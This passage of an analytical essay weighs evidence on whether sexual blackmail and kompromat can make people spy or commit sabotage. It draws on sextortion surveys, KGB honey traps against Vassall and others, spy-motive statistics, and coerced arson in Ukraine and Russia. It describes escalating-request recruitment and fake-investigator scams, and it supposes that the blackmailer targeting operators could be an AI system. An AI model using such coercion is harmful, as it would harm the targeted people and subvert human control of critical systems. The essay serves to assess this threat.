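For every action on the survey's list, more of the people who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful. The most common action was confronting the perpetrator, probably because almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners. A sailor whose blackmailer is in an office in Manila can't do that, but he can turn to his command, a chaplain or an investigative agency.

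### How often do blackmailers carry out the threat?

In Thorn's survey, 17 percent of victims knew that the blackmailer had carried out a threat, and 12 percent knew that he had spread their images or personal information. A third of the victims who knew their blackmailer in person said he had followed through, compared with 8 percent of those who knew him only online. This difference helps explain why older studies, in which many of the blackmailers were partners or ex-partners, found much higher figures.

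The 8 percent figure is encouraging for someone facing a stranger, but it can understate the risk of exposure. A blackmailer may send a picture to a colleague who never tells the victim, and some images may have stayed private because the victims met the blackmailer's demands.

Thorn's figures don't compare the risk of exposure after payment with the risk after refusal, so they don't show whether paying reduces that risk. The evidence on payment is about further demands. Nearly all the payers on the Reddit forum for victims faced another demand, and an NCIS division chief told Myers that scammers always ask for more from anyone who pays. So payment is a poor way to end the demands, but it might still delay exposure, which a frightened person may want.

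The low rate among strangers may not apply to a blackmailer who has chosen one valuable target, either. A scammer with hundreds of victims loses little by moving on to the next, but an intelligence officer who has spent months on a reactor operator is less likely to give up after the first refusal. The officer also has a reason not to release the material, since he can use it only once.

### Fear, shame and a deadline

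Threats can come soon after a victim sends an image. Thorn found that 29 percent of young victims who had knowingly sent an image to someone they knew only online faced a demand within a day, compared with 7 percent of those who had sent one to someone they knew in person.

Laboratory research gives some idea of how such pressure affects decisions. In 1987 the Israeli psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students a series of decision problems on a computer, without a tight deadline, and told some of them that they might receive electric shocks. The threat alone made students more likely to answer before looking at all the options and less systematic in going through them.

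Irving Janis and Leon Mann studied decisions under stress in the 1970s. They described how someone who sees serious risks in every option, and thinks there is no time to find a better one, tends to search frantically and seize on whatever promises immediate relief. A blackmailer's deadline can put a victim in this state, and the option that promises relief is usually payment. Waiting, telling a supervisor, or checking whether the blackmailer knows anyone's name might be better choices, but they don't stop the messages right away.

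Shame discourages people from telling anyone, because confiding in even one person reveals some of what the blackmailer is threatening to expose. One Danish woman told Umbach and colleagues that she dealt with it alone because she didn't want others to see the pictures. A Mexican man said nothing "so as not to be seen as weak." The youngest victims may be getting more reluctant to confide in others. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports that preteens, who often feared shame and judgement, were less likely than in past years to tell anyone about an online sexual experience.

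Many people don't panic. The most common feelings among the adults in the ten-country survey were annoyance and anger, and men were more likely than women to say that they were fine with what had happened or found it funny. One Australian man, who was probably describing a prank rather than blackmail, wrote, "We're all army boys who were having a laugh." In an earlier survey of 957 victims in three countries, 39 percent described neutral or positive feelings about their most significant experience.

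Others suffer for a long time. The interview studies that Umbach and colleagues review describe post-traumatic stress, depression, isolation, self-blame and constant fear that it will happen again. In their own survey, a third of victims said the experience had harmed their mental health.

Panic may help a blackmailer who wants money, but not one who needs an operator to follow a technical procedure without mistakes. The pressure that makes a person more likely to agree could easily make them worse at the task. The students in Keinan's experiment were only choosing answers on a screen, so it doesn't show how badly fear would affect a trained person doing familiar work.

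### Self-harm and suicide

In Thorn's survey, 15 percent of the young victims had physically hurt themselves in response to the threat. Among those who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, the figure was 28 percent. Nine percent of all victims said the blackmailer had demanded that they hurt themselves.

Suicide is far rarer, and no reliable rate exists. Between October 2021 and March 2023, American federal investigators received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors, involving at least 12,600 victims. They connected at least 20 suicides to these cases, or about one known death for every 630 known victims. The true rate could be lower, because most victims never report, or higher, because a family may never learn of the blackmail. No comparable figure exists for adults or service members, although several of the South Carolina prisoners' victims killed themselves.

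Victims of sextortion can die by suicide within hours of the first message, as two 17-year-old boys did in widely reported American cases from early 2022. Both had already sent money, and the blackmailers had demanded more. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and these cases became known partly because the deaths were so sudden, so they may not be typical. They still show that the first few hours can be the most dangerous, and that paying doesn't remove the danger.

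A blackmailer who wants continued obedience gains nothing from a target's suicide, and the death may lead investigators to him, as one did in South Carolina. But he can't know in advance which targets will react this way, and many blackmailers have shown that they don't care if a target dies.

### The sailor who told his supervisor

Myers's article describes the best-documented refusal by a service member, a junior sailor stationed on the East Coast. On Adult Friend Finder, a casual-sex website, he met someone who appeared to be a woman and who suggested moving to Skype. They both undressed in front of their webcams. He had never done anything like this before. She then demanded $150 and threatened to send the recording to his family and friends.

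The sailor didn't pay. He went to his supervisor, whom he had chosen carefully. He described the supervisor as "a relatively rugged individual" whom he got along with well and who seemed likely to know what to do. The supervisor asked whether the blackmailer had the names of anyone the sailor knew, and then asked, "What are you worried about?"

The sailor reported the threat up his chain of command and then to NCIS. Within a week he had met an agent and handed over the saved messages. The scammer contacted him once more, and he ignored it. He never saw the Skype account online again. He searched the internet for the video several times and didn't find it. He thought it had helped that he had no Facebook account through which a stranger could find his friends. NCIS notified his command, but nobody in the leadership ever raised the incident with him.

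By asking the question, the supervisor checked how bad the threat really was, which a frightened person struggles to do alone. The sailor then faced a fairly small practical problem instead of a choice between paying and disgrace. If the supervisor had laughed or started talking about discipline, the sailor might have gone back to his phone and paid.

One good outcome doesn't show that reporting is usually safe. The NCIS agent handling the case put the sailor in touch with Myers, and an agency that wants more people to come forward is unlikely to introduce a journalist to someone whose career suffered for doing so. The sailor was also lucky that the demand was small, the scammer apparently knew none of his friends, and nobody was claiming that the woman was underage. A married officer with a large online following would have had more to worry about.

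### From survey respondents to operators

Surveys probably understate the share of people who pay. Many who paid are embarrassed to admit it, even anonymously. Surveys also count half-serious threats that were easy to ignore, and they miss anyone who died. Police and FBI records likely overstate the share, because people who lost money or were badly frightened are more likely to complain than someone who blocked a clumsy scammer and forgot about him. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two.

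Police records can't show how often victims tell someone about a threat, because everyone in them has either told somebody or come to investigators' notice through a payment. Surveys are the only guide, and their results can change with how researchers ask. In 2023, Thorn asked 9-to-17-year-olds near the end of a survey whether someone had threatened them, and 6 percent said yes. In 2024, it asked a similar question near the beginning, and 20 percent of 13-to-17-year-olds said yes. Thorn thinks sextortion has become more common, but that the question's position may also have affected the results.

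Young enlisted people resemble the older respondents in these surveys in age and in how they use the internet. Plant operators and missile crews are mostly older, and their employers have screened them, which might reduce the number who become victims in the first place. *Psychological factors leading to sextortion* (2024) compares 89 victims, most of whom faced demands for money, with 212 people who had never been victims, and finds that lower conscientiousness and greater anxiety about relationships predicted being a victim. However, four-fifths of the victims were men and four-fifths of the comparison group were women, so some of the difference may be between the sexes. The findings also concern only who becomes a victim, and a conscientious person might be more ashamed afterwards.

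The effect of training is even harder to judge. Operators practise staying calm and following procedures when equipment fails, and some of that composure may carry over. But simulator training doesn't prepare them for a threat to send a video to their daughter. Operators are also likely to have more to lose than teenagers, but to have a security office that expects reports of such threats. These differences have opposite effects, and the surveys can't show which is stronger.

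The biggest difference is the demand. Blackmailers asked the people in Thorn's survey for pictures, meetings, relationships and money, which a victim can usually provide alone, at home, in a few minutes. None of them had to do something that might get someone killed, at a guarded workplace with a colleague watching.

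## Did kompromat produce reliable spies?

Intelligence services have used compromising material to demand secrets, although nobody has documented a sextortion ring demanding them from American troops. Soviet-bloc services used such material for decades, mostly against foreigners living in or visiting their capitals. Six of their targets became well known, and they responded very differently.

| Target | Position | When the pressure began | What he did |
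|---|---|---|---|
| John Vassall | Clerk at the British embassy in Moscow | 1955 | Spied for almost seven years, until police arrested him |
| Irvin Scarbeck | American diplomat in Warsaw | 1960 | Supplied information for under four months and confessed when questioned |
| Clayton Lonetree | American Marine guard in Moscow and Vienna | About 1986 | Supplied papers for up to a year or so, then confessed unprompted |
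| Joseph Alsop | American columnist visiting Moscow | 1957 | Refused and told the American ambassador |
| Sir Geoffrey Harrison | British ambassador in Moscow | 1968 | Told the Foreign Office |
| Louis Guibaud | French attaché in Moscow | 1962 | Reportedly killed himself |

Cases like these usually become public because something went badly wrong for one side, so counting them doesn't show how often the method worked. They are more useful for seeing how it worked and what it depended on.

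Whether kompromat produced reliable spies depended partly on whether the blackmailer could have the target arrested. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, could have a foreigner arrested, while the South Carolina prisoners had to impersonate a police officer. A blackmailer in another country, whether a person or an AI system, usually has only the pictures as leverage.

### From theatre tickets to the first document

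The steps are clearest in Vassall's case. *The Scandalous Case of John Vassall* (Dunton, 2019) draws largely on Vassall's autobiography, so many of the details rest on his word.

The KGB looked for people with a secret and few friends. Vassall was 29 when he arrived in Moscow in March 1954 to work for the naval attaché, and he later described himself as desperately lonely. He was also gay, and sex between men was then a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. Mikhailsky, a Polish embassy employee and Soviet agent, got him tickets for concerts and plays and introduced him to Russian men. The KGB reached other targets through local staff too. The woman who led Lonetree to the KGB worked at the American embassy, and Harrison had an affair with a maid at the British one.

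One of the Russians arranged a dinner in a private room at the Hotel Berlin. Vassall drank a lot of wine, which someone may have drugged, and his hosts suggested that he lie down on a divan. They told him to undress, three men joined him on the bed, and others took photographs. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Secrets revealed of gay 'honey trap' that made spy of Vassall*, he remembered very strong lighting, presumably to help the photographer.

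Then nothing happened for months. In March 1955 the same Russian introduced Vassall to a military officer, and the two went to bed in a Moscow flat. A knock on the door interrupted them. Men were waiting in the next room, and two more guarded the way out. They questioned him politely for several hours and showed him the photographs from the hotel. They said that if he didn't cooperate, they would send the pictures to the embassy, the press and his family, and he could face trial under Soviet law. He refused to sign a confession, but they let him go home on condition that he met them again the next evening.

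At first they only wanted to see him every three weeks for a chat, and they asked which of his colleagues he liked and disliked. That summer they began to press him for papers. He gave in after about eight months of persuasion, more than a year and a half after arriving in Moscow. Just before Christmas they gave him a cigarette box containing a large sum of roubles, which he said he was afraid to refuse.

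Vassall stood to lose his job and perhaps his freedom if the KGB released its humiliating photographs of him. Once he had handed over his first document, he could hardly tell his superiors about the photographs without also admitting that he had spied. Each delivery gave the KGB something worse to threaten him with, so it had less and less need to mention the photographs.

Small first requests also work on people who aren't being threatened. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Burkett explains that a case officer (the person who recruits and runs a spy) may start by asking for something like an internal telephone directory. The new contact wants to see himself as consistent, so the next request is harder to refuse. Burkett also cites Chinese interrogators in the Korean War, who led captured American airmen from admitting that life at home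 wasn't perfect to confessing to germ warfare. He says the interrogators did this without threats, which is hard to accept because the airmen were prisoners of war.

The method was slow. The KGB could spend months on a clerk who had given it only gossip, because he would keep his access and almost any naval secret was worth having. A blackmailer who needs a single act on a particular night doesn't have that much time.

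### Why Vassall kept going

Vassall went back to London in 1956 and assumed his troubles were over. But the KGB had already arranged for him to meet an officer called Gregory near an Underground station on the Finchley Road, and he felt compelled to go. Over the next six years he worked in naval intelligence, in the private office of a junior minister, and in the Admiralty's military branch. He took documents to his handler for copying and later photographed them himself. In 1961, after the trial of another Soviet spy ring, the KGB told him to stop until further notice, then reactivated him shortly after Christmas.

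The blackmail of Vassall succeeded by the standard of reliable action. For years he did what the KGB asked and kept quiet. The KGB could also check on him easily, because the documents he delivered showed that he had done the work. But an official inquiry under Lord Radcliffe concluded that a more adventurous spy in the military branch could have obtained far more secret material, and the Russians showed little interest in what he brought from the minister's office. He took his most important papers only in the last weeks before his arrest in September 1962.

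People have disagreed about why Vassall kept spying. The judge who sentenced him to 18 years said that one compelling reason was "pure, selfish greed." Vassall earned about £700 a year but rented a flat for £500, dressed well and took holidays in Capri and Egypt, though he said he had inherited some money. The National Archives' *Spies, social climbers and suspicious stories from the files of MI5* says that he was blackmailed into spying and received payments for it.

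Dunton is more sympathetic than the judge. He thinks Vassall used the money to build a fantasy life that took his mind off the trouble he was in. He also stresses how kind the KGB officers were to Vassall after threatening him. They took a fatherly interest in him and asked for his views on homosexuality, and Gregory assured him that his information served the cause of peace.

Resentment may also have played a part. The historian Patrick Higgins, whom Dunton quotes, points to Vassall's resentment of his superiors and his dreams of a grander life. In his confession, Vassall complained that senior officials in Moscow had left junior staff to fend for themselves. Dunton finds this a poor excuse, since Vassall had a busier social life than most diplomats.

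Greed seems unlikely to have been his original motive, because the roubles arrived after the photographs, the threats and apparently the first documents. But it could easily explain why he never tried to stop. Once he was in London, the KGB could no longer put him on trial in Moscow, yet he still turned up to meetings. By then he had several reasons to continue: he feared exposure as a gay man and as a spy, he had a comfortable income, and his handler listened to him. Nobody can say how long the photographs alone would have kept him spying.

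### Two who complied for a while

Irvin Scarbeck, who managed general services at the American embassy in Warsaw, was also having an affair. The story comes from the D.C. Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *Irvin C. Scarbeck, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1962), which drew much of it from his own statements to investigators.

On the night of 22 December 1960, several men, one in militia uniform, walked in on Scarbeck in bed with Urszula Discher, a Polish woman whose flat he was paying for, and took photographs. The police took Discher away and threatened her with prison and forced prostitution. Two other men arrived and told Scarbeck that Discher would go to prison and that his career would be finished once the embassy heard about the affair. They then offered to try to prevent both in return for documents.

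Scarbeck answered that he would never give them anything that endangered American security, but he agreed to meet them again. He first gave them unclassified papers. Five or six weeks later he brought them a despatch by the ambassador marked "Secret," which they photographed and returned in about 15 minutes. He also passed on information from two other classified despatches.

Scarbeck had already refused offers of money. He wanted a Polish passport for Discher and asked the security men to help her get one. She got it early in April 1961 and left for West Germany at once. He accepted 1,600 marks (about $400) because he was worried about how she would live, and he insisted that it was a loan. His meetings with the security men ended at about the same time. When an American official questioned him in Bonn that June, he signed a statement the same day. The trial judge gave him three consecutive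 ten-year sentences.

Scarbeck broke his promise about American security within six weeks, which shows that a first refusal can mean little. His reasons are harder to separate. Discher, whom he loved, was threatened with violence and imprisonment, which goes beyond blackmail. His behaviour suggests that this threat mattered to him at least as much as his career, though he also had an obvious reason to tell investigators that it did. The arrangement lasted less than four months, and part of the pressure on him ended when she crossed the border.

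Clayton Lonetree's case involved less blackmail than its reputation suggests. According to the military appeal opinion in *United States v. Lonetree*, others described him as a loner, and he met Violetta Seina, a young Soviet woman, in a Moscow subway station. According to *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014), published by ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' recollections, she introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha," a KGB officer named Aleksey Yefimov. Yefimov asked him to become a "friend of the Soviet Union," and Lonetree gave him confidential information, including floor plans of the Moscow embassy. After a transfer to Vienna in 1986, Lonetree handed over plans of the embassy there, along with burn bags (sacks of secret papers to be destroyed).

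Lonetree's main motive seems to have been affection for Seina. The affair broke the rules for Marine guards, so the KGB could have threatened to report it, but there is little evidence that it did. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), a friend from Vienna testifies that Lonetree said a KGB agent was "putting him under pressure" for information, which may mean a threat or just persistent asking. There was also some money, $2,500 according to a post on RallyPoint, a social network for military people. The post also says that Lonetree allegedly refused to plant a bug in the embassy and supplied building plans instead. If true, he was more willing to hand over documents than to carry out a physical task, but the source is weak.

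On 14 December 1986 Lonetree approached the CIA's station chief in Vienna and confessed. A source in Los Angeles Times' *Soviet in U.S. Embassy Tied to Spying Case* (1987) said that no one had known about the spying until then. According to the RallyPoint post, a new handler had promised two days before the confession to help him see Seina again, so the KGB may have been offering him what he wanted when he gave himself up. A court-martial sentenced him to 30 years, which his commander reduced to 25.

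### Alsop, Harrison and Guibaud

Joseph Alsop, one of Washington's most influential columnists, was a fierce anti-communist and secretly gay. In Moscow in 1957, KGB men photographed him with a man in a hotel room and confronted him. Alsop told his friend Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador, and soon left the country. He wrote a full account for the CIA, which shared it with the FBI, and J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told other senior officials about it. Around 1970 someone mailed copies of the photographs to several people in Washington. Alsop kept attacking the Soviet Union in his column until he retired.

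Alsop was unusually well placed to refuse because he was rich and well connected, didn't work for the government, and was a friend of the ambassador. Vassall wrote that his own ambassador was the very last person he could have gone to, because the man seemed cold and incapable of understanding. The junior sailor who told his supervisor was lucky, like Alsop, to know someone senior who was likely to help. A kinder ambassador might still not have saved Vassall, who also feared a Soviet prison.

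Harrison had more at stake than Alsop because he was the British ambassador. In 1968, after the KGB confronted him over his affair with the maid, he told the Foreign Office, which recalled him. The story stayed out of public view until a newspaper published it in 1981. No evidence has emerged that he gave the KGB anything. The KGB failed to recruit him, but it still gained something by forcing a British ambassador out of his post.

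The story of Louis Guibaud comes mainly from Yuri Krotkov, a Soviet playwright who helped the KGB entrap foreigners and defected in London in 1963. The American journalist John Barron published it in his 1974 book *KGB*. According to Krotkov, KGB officers showed Guibaud photographs of himself with a woman and told him to choose between cooperation and exposure. Guibaud shot himself in the summer of 1962, but the evidence linking his death to the confrontation is largely Krotkov's account.

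Krotkov was also working against Guibaud's ambassador, Maurice Dejean, with whom the KGB tried a gentler method. An actress seduced Dejean, and a man posing as her husband burst in, beat him and threatened to go to court. Dejean asked a well-placed Soviet acquaintance for help. The acquaintance was really the KGB general in charge of the operation, and he made the complaint go away. The plot is much the same as the South Carolina prisoners' one with the girlfriend and angry father, except that here the official did the victim a favour, which the KGB hoped he would later return.

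The KGB's operation against Dejean never had much chance to produce a reliable spy. Guibaud's death reportedly troubled Krotkov and helped him decide to defect, and what he told Western intelligence ended the operation. President de Gaulle recalled Dejean in 1964, and investigators found no proof that he had betrayed secrets. If Krotkov's account is right, the KGB lost Dejean, the more valuable target, because it pushed Guibaud too hard.

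### What 209 Americans can and can't tell us

The most careful count of spies' motives is in Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a study for PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security. Herbig used published sources to classify the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including some whom the authorities stopped before they passed anything on.

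| Began offending | People | Money was the sole or primary motive | Coercion was the sole or primary motive | Coercion was a motive of any strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 30 | 5 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 | 0 | 2 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 25 | 0 | 2 |

Coercion was the main motive for about 2 percent of the 209 people in Herbig's study and played some part for about 5 percent. These figures probably overstate the role of kompromat, because Herbig's coercion category also includes threats to harm relatives living under communist rule.

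Taylor and Snow (2010), in *Cold War Spies*, used separate data and found that money was the primary motive in 55.4 percent of American cases, compared with 54 percent in Herbig's figures for the two earlier periods combined. Taylor and Snow's chart of motives by decade includes money, ideology, ingratiation (spying to please someone) and disgruntlement, but not coercion.

The figures give the share of known offenders who were coerced. Like the sextortion counts, they don't give a success rate, so they don't show that blackmail rarely works. Alsop is missing from the data because he refused, which is not a crime, and anyone who reported a threat straight away is missing for the same reason. The data also leave out anyone who gave in and was never caught.

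Herbig's seven cases can't establish how often blackmail worked, because nobody outside the foreign services concerned knows how many Americans they threatened. The services themselves may not have kept count. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the authorities eventually caught half of the Americans who gave in before 1980. Herbig's seven cases would then mean that 14 had given in. The success rate would be 70 percent if the services had threatened 20 people, but 1 percent if they had threatened 1,400.

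Another reason the share is low is that many spies volunteered, including about 60 percent of the 67 who began after 1989. Foreign intelligence services recruited only about 60 percent of the rest, or roughly 16 people. None of the 16 acted mainly under coercion, but such a small group is weak evidence of what foreign services can do.

Herbig attributes the decline in coercion to growing acceptance of gay people and to the end of the Iron Curtain, which had left relatives in the East exposed to threats. Both explanations are plausible for the years after 1989, but they don't fit the timing very well. Coercion had already disappeared as a main motive among those who began spying in the 1980s, when the Berlin Wall stood for almost the whole decade. Chance could explain some of the drop. If the five cases were distributed at random among the 142 people in the first two groups, all five would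 fall in the earlier group about 2 percent of the time. Perhaps Soviet-bloc services had less reason to threaten anyone when so many Americans were offering to sell secrets.

Spies' motives are uncertain. Herbig acknowledges that ranking them is subjective and that spies tend to justify themselves after arrest. A captured spy has good reason to say he was forced. Vassall at first expected the authorities to treat him as a victim and not to prosecute. Conversely, a judge or journalist may wrongly treat a nice flat as proof of greed.

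Earlier generations probably attributed some spying to blackmail when there had been none. Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence officer who spied for Russia before the First World War, was for decades the standard example of a man blackmailed over his homosexuality. In 1950 a US Senate committee relied on his story to argue for excluding gay people from government jobs. Later historians found good evidence that the Russians had paid Redl well, but little evidence that they had blackmailed him.

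### Why professionals prefer volunteers

Like Charney and Irvin, Burkett thinks coerced spies do only as much as they must, and he adds that they tend to be angry and resentful. CIA training discourages coercion for this reason, and also because a case officer usually meets an agent in a foreign country, where both may be breaking the law and an agent who hates the officer has plenty of chances to betray or attack him.

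The police have fewer worries of this kind because, as Burkett points out, the FBI can offer an informant a choice between cooperation and jail. This weakens his argument as a general rule, because the KGB in Moscow was in the FBI's position, not the CIA's. Its officers were on home ground, could arrest the target and had little to fear from him. His argument is still a good reason for a service to avoid blackmail abroad, and it applies to anyone trying to control an operator from another country.

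A former KGB officer's account supports Burkett's preference for persuasion. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in debt, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to sell some information for $50,000, intending to do it only once. Viktor Cherkashin, who ran counterintelligence there for the KGB, could have threatened to expose him. According to the memoir that Burkett quotes, Cherkashin instead told Ames that the KGB's only concern was Ames's safety, and asked who inside the KGB might tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union, and his spying lasted nine years.

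Cherkashin made no threat, but fear of exposure still did much of the work. Ames had just committed a serious crime, and the people on his list were the ones most likely to reveal it. The KGB presented itself as his protector, as it had with Dejean. (Retired spies also like to describe themselves as subtle, and Cherkashin's memoir is no exception.)

Willing spies can last a long time. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary from the Cubans, and John Walker sold the US Navy's codes for nearly two decades. Spying for so long is a strain, and part of a good handler's job is to calm the spy. Herbig quotes a CIA study saying that handling should "stabilize and reassure the spy." Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, wrote to his handlers that he hated their silences. It is hard to reassure someone while threatening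 to ruin him, which may be why Vassall's handlers mostly stopped making threats.

There is also substantial evidence that kompromat could produce useful spies. Vassall supplied secrets for longer than many volunteers do. Scarbeck, who had no interest in money and said he would never harm his country, supplied a Secret document in less than six weeks. Soviet-bloc services also kept staging these encounters for decades, which they probably would not have done if they had gained nothing from them.

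The KGB's persistence is weaker evidence that kompromat worked than it seems, because a failed attempt in Moscow did the KGB little harm. Alsop went home, Harrison lost his post, and the KGB could try someone else the following month. Like a scammer with a long list of names, it could tolerate many refusals. An attacker who needs a particular operator can't, because a single refusal may alert the employer and close off the only route in.

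None of these professionals compares what coerced agents produced with what willing agents produced, so their view remains an opinion. It still deserves weight because they ran spies and Cold War cases mostly fit it.

### Online honey traps since 2019

Newspapers now use "honey trap" for almost any case in which a spy pretends to be an attractive woman online, whether or not anyone makes a threat. In December 2019, Indian police arrested seven navy sailors on suspicion of passing information to Pakistani intelligence. According to early press reports citing investigators, women befriended the sailors on Facebook, and handlers then used the sexual conversations between them to blackmail the sailors.

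India's National Investigation Agency, which took over the case, emphasized money instead. It said the sailors had met Pakistanis on social media and shared information about the movements of ships and submarines in return for money, which intermediaries in India paid into the sailors' bank accounts. Both explanations could be true, since blackmail might have started the spying and payment kept it going. But the public evidence doesn't show how many of the sailors were threatened, or whether any of those who were threatened also turned down money.

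A later Indian case looks more clearly like spying for money. In June 2025 police in Rajasthan arrested Vishal Yadav, a civilian clerk at naval headquarters in New Delhi. They said he had sent secrets to someone calling herself Priya Sharma, who paid him about 200,000 rupees (roughly $2,300) in all. He was reportedly short of money because of an addiction to online games. Nothing in the police account suggests that she threatened him.

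Affection can lead someone to disclose secrets without money or threats. David Slater, a retired American army officer, worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. In 2025 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose national defence information about the war in Ukraine to someone who claimed to be a woman on a foreign dating site. The messages that prosecutors published contain flattery and questions about his work, and in one the sender calls him her "secret informant love." The sender could have used his first indiscreet reply to blackmail him, but prosecutors alleged no threat in the charges.

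## Can blackmail make people commit sabotage?

Vassall and Scarbeck gave their blackmailers documents, which a frightened person can do quietly and alone, but sabotage is a much greater demand. The strongest evidence that blackmail can bring it about comes from the war in Ukraine, where each side accuses the other of forcing civilians to carry out arson or bombings. Both mostly publicise plots they stopped, and each wants the other to look cruel, so their announcements are better evidence of what handlers tried than of how often it worked.

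### The schoolgirl in Ternopil

In March 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced that it had detained a 14-year-old girl in the western city of Ternopil. According to its announcement, *SSU and National Police detain 14-year-old enemy agent*, Russian intelligence noticed her on the messaging app Telegram, where she was looking for quick money. Russian officers hacked her phone and threatened to put her private photos online. She agreed to work for them, made a bomb on their instructions and left it under a car beside the police headquarters. Ukrainian officers found it and made it safe. The girl became a suspect in a terrorism case and faced a possible sentence of ten years.

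The threat may not have been the only pressure on her. The human rights group ZMINA noted in *Russian intelligence recruited a Ukrainian schoolgirl in the Ternopil Oblast* (2025) that, according to the National Police, the Russians had also offered her money. The International Bar Association's legal commentary *Russia's exploitation of children in the war in Ukraine* treats her case as blackmail instead of payment, but if the police are right, it was both. She had been looking for work before anyone threatened her, and other teenagers planted bombs that winter for money alone.

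By the standard of reliable action, the handlers came close. The girl did what they asked, and nothing in the SBU's announcement suggests that she told anyone, though the SBU didn't explain how it found out. (Another child in the region, a sixth-grader, reported a Russian approach to the police.)

The SBU also says the handlers meant to set off the bomb remotely and kill her with it. It made the same claim about two boys in Ivano-Frankivsk earlier that month, who had agreed to plant bombs for $1,700, according to Kyiv Post. *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage*, an Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) article, instead reports that the bomb that killed one of them went off prematurely. If the SBU is right, the handlers needed obedience only once and didn't mind losing the recruit, whereas the KGB needed Vassall alive and in his job.

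### Paid first, threatened later

More than 1,100 Ukrainians have been accused of arson, terrorism or sabotage since 2022, about a fifth of them minors, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian teens are committing acts of betrayal*. Most seem to have acted for money. Handlers often wait until a recruit hesitates before threatening blackmail.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside the shadow war between Russia and Ukraine that exploits teens* (2026) describes Vika, who was 18 and out of work when a stranger offered her $2,500 to take a package to a police station in Mykolaiv. On the way to collect it, she lost her nerve and texted her boyfriend that she had almost made "a fatal mistake." The stranger, who called himself Danylo, began to threaten her, then promised that no one would hurt her if she followed through.

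Danylo's threats overcame her hesitation, and she carried on. He directed her by phone, called her a "good girl" and raised the fee to $3,000. SBU officers had been watching, and when they stopped her near the station and asked her a direct question, she told them that she might be carrying an explosive. She later said that she had felt "under some hypnosis."

An SBU agent who worked on her case said the jobs usually start small and become more serious. By the time they turn violent, the handlers can threaten to expose what the recruit has already done. They don't need to find compromising material because the first tasks create it. The KGB gained the same hold over Vassall when he gave it his first document.

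A 15-year-old in Kharkiv, whom IWPR calls D, went through similar stages. He posted a job advertisement for about $10 and painted insulting graffiti about President Zelensky for about $20. Then his handlers told him to burn the power equipment at a railway station for $240, and said they would harm his father if he refused. He burned it. This is one of the clearest accounts of someone damaging working infrastructure under a threat, but his handlers threatened violence, and D also said he wanted the money for food and clothes.

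Another Kharkiv teenager, a 15-year-old girl, refused a job when the recruiters told her it was arson. They got round her refusal by lying, telling her that she would be helping to catch a corrupt policeman. She left a package outside a police station, believing it held a listening device, but it held a bomb, which exploded.

### Callers posing as investigators

A blackmailer who has no compromising photos can accuse the target of an invented crime. On 3 July 2026 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) and the National Police warned that Russian agents were posing as Ukrainian investigators, and said they had uncovered dozens of attempts that year. According to the SBU's *SSU warns* (2026), the agents take personal details from online shops' customer databases and send the target a forged summons over an invented offence, such as buying medicine from a Russian website. A supposed officer then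 offers to have the case dropped if the target carries out some tasks.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainians think their own security service is calling—it's Russia recruiting saboteurs* (2026) describes a series of escalating tasks. They start with watching a particular person and later include carrying parcels, burning a military vehicle and sabotaging critical infrastructure. Some callers want money as well as these tasks, or instead of them.

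An earlier warning from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), *SSU warns of escalating 'false flag' recruitment attempts targeting Ukrainians*, describes a version that starts on a dating site. Someone using a fake woman's profile chats with a man and collects his details. Someone posing as an SBU officer then accuses him of collaborating with Russia, claiming that the woman works for Russian intelligence. The South Carolina prisoners used almost the same method, including a fake policeman.

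Much of what the SBU calls blackmail here is deception, because a target who believes the caller may think the authorities want the job done. That belief makes him easier to direct, but a call to the real SBU would end it. The SBU counted only the attempts it uncovered, so its count doesn't show how many people obeyed.

### Defrauded pensioners in Russia

Russians have had similar calls since 2022. Mediazona (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, found that by 2024 arson organised by phone scammers had almost completely replaced arson by opponents of the war. Meduza (2025), another independent outlet, cites Mediazona's count of six scam-driven attacks in 2022 and at least 92 in 2024. Many of the 2024 attacks came close together. Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* (2024) counts 34 between 13 and 22 December, mostly against banks and police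 cars.

Harry Stevens's *Scammers, Saps, and Saboteurs* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes three methods scammers use to get victims to commit sabotage. Some take a victim's savings and offer to return them if the victim carries out a task. Others pose as Russian security officers and assign a secret mission, such as burning a recruitment office that Ukrainian spies have supposedly taken over. In the newest method, which is closest to blackmail, the scammer says that someone took out a loan in the victim's name and gave the money to the Ukrainian military, and threatens to pass the "evidence" to the authorities. Victims have good reason to fear this, since a Russian court sentenced a dual citizen to 12 years in prison for donating about $52 to a Ukrainian charity.

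Scammers may need many conversations to get someone to act. One 82-year-old spoke to several scammers 155 times in nine days. Galina Ivanova, who was 76 when a court sentenced her, poured lighter fluid on a minivan near a St Petersburg recruitment office while on the phone to a man she took for an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The van burned only briefly, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years* (2025). Her 10-year sentence was harsher than most. Russian investigators say that coercion doesn't remove criminal liability (The Moscow Times, 2025), but of the 56 verdicts that Mediazona found, 30 were suspended sentences and 13 sent the defendant to jail or prison.

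These people complied, but often carried out the attacks badly. Meduza's *Arson by proxy* (2023) describes at least 16 early cases in which older Russians attacked banks and conscription offices without hiding from cameras or the police, and almost all the attempts failed. Stevens finds no substantial evidence of strategic damage from the later attacks either. He thinks the scammers mainly want to spread fear and distrust, which even a small fire in Moscow can do.

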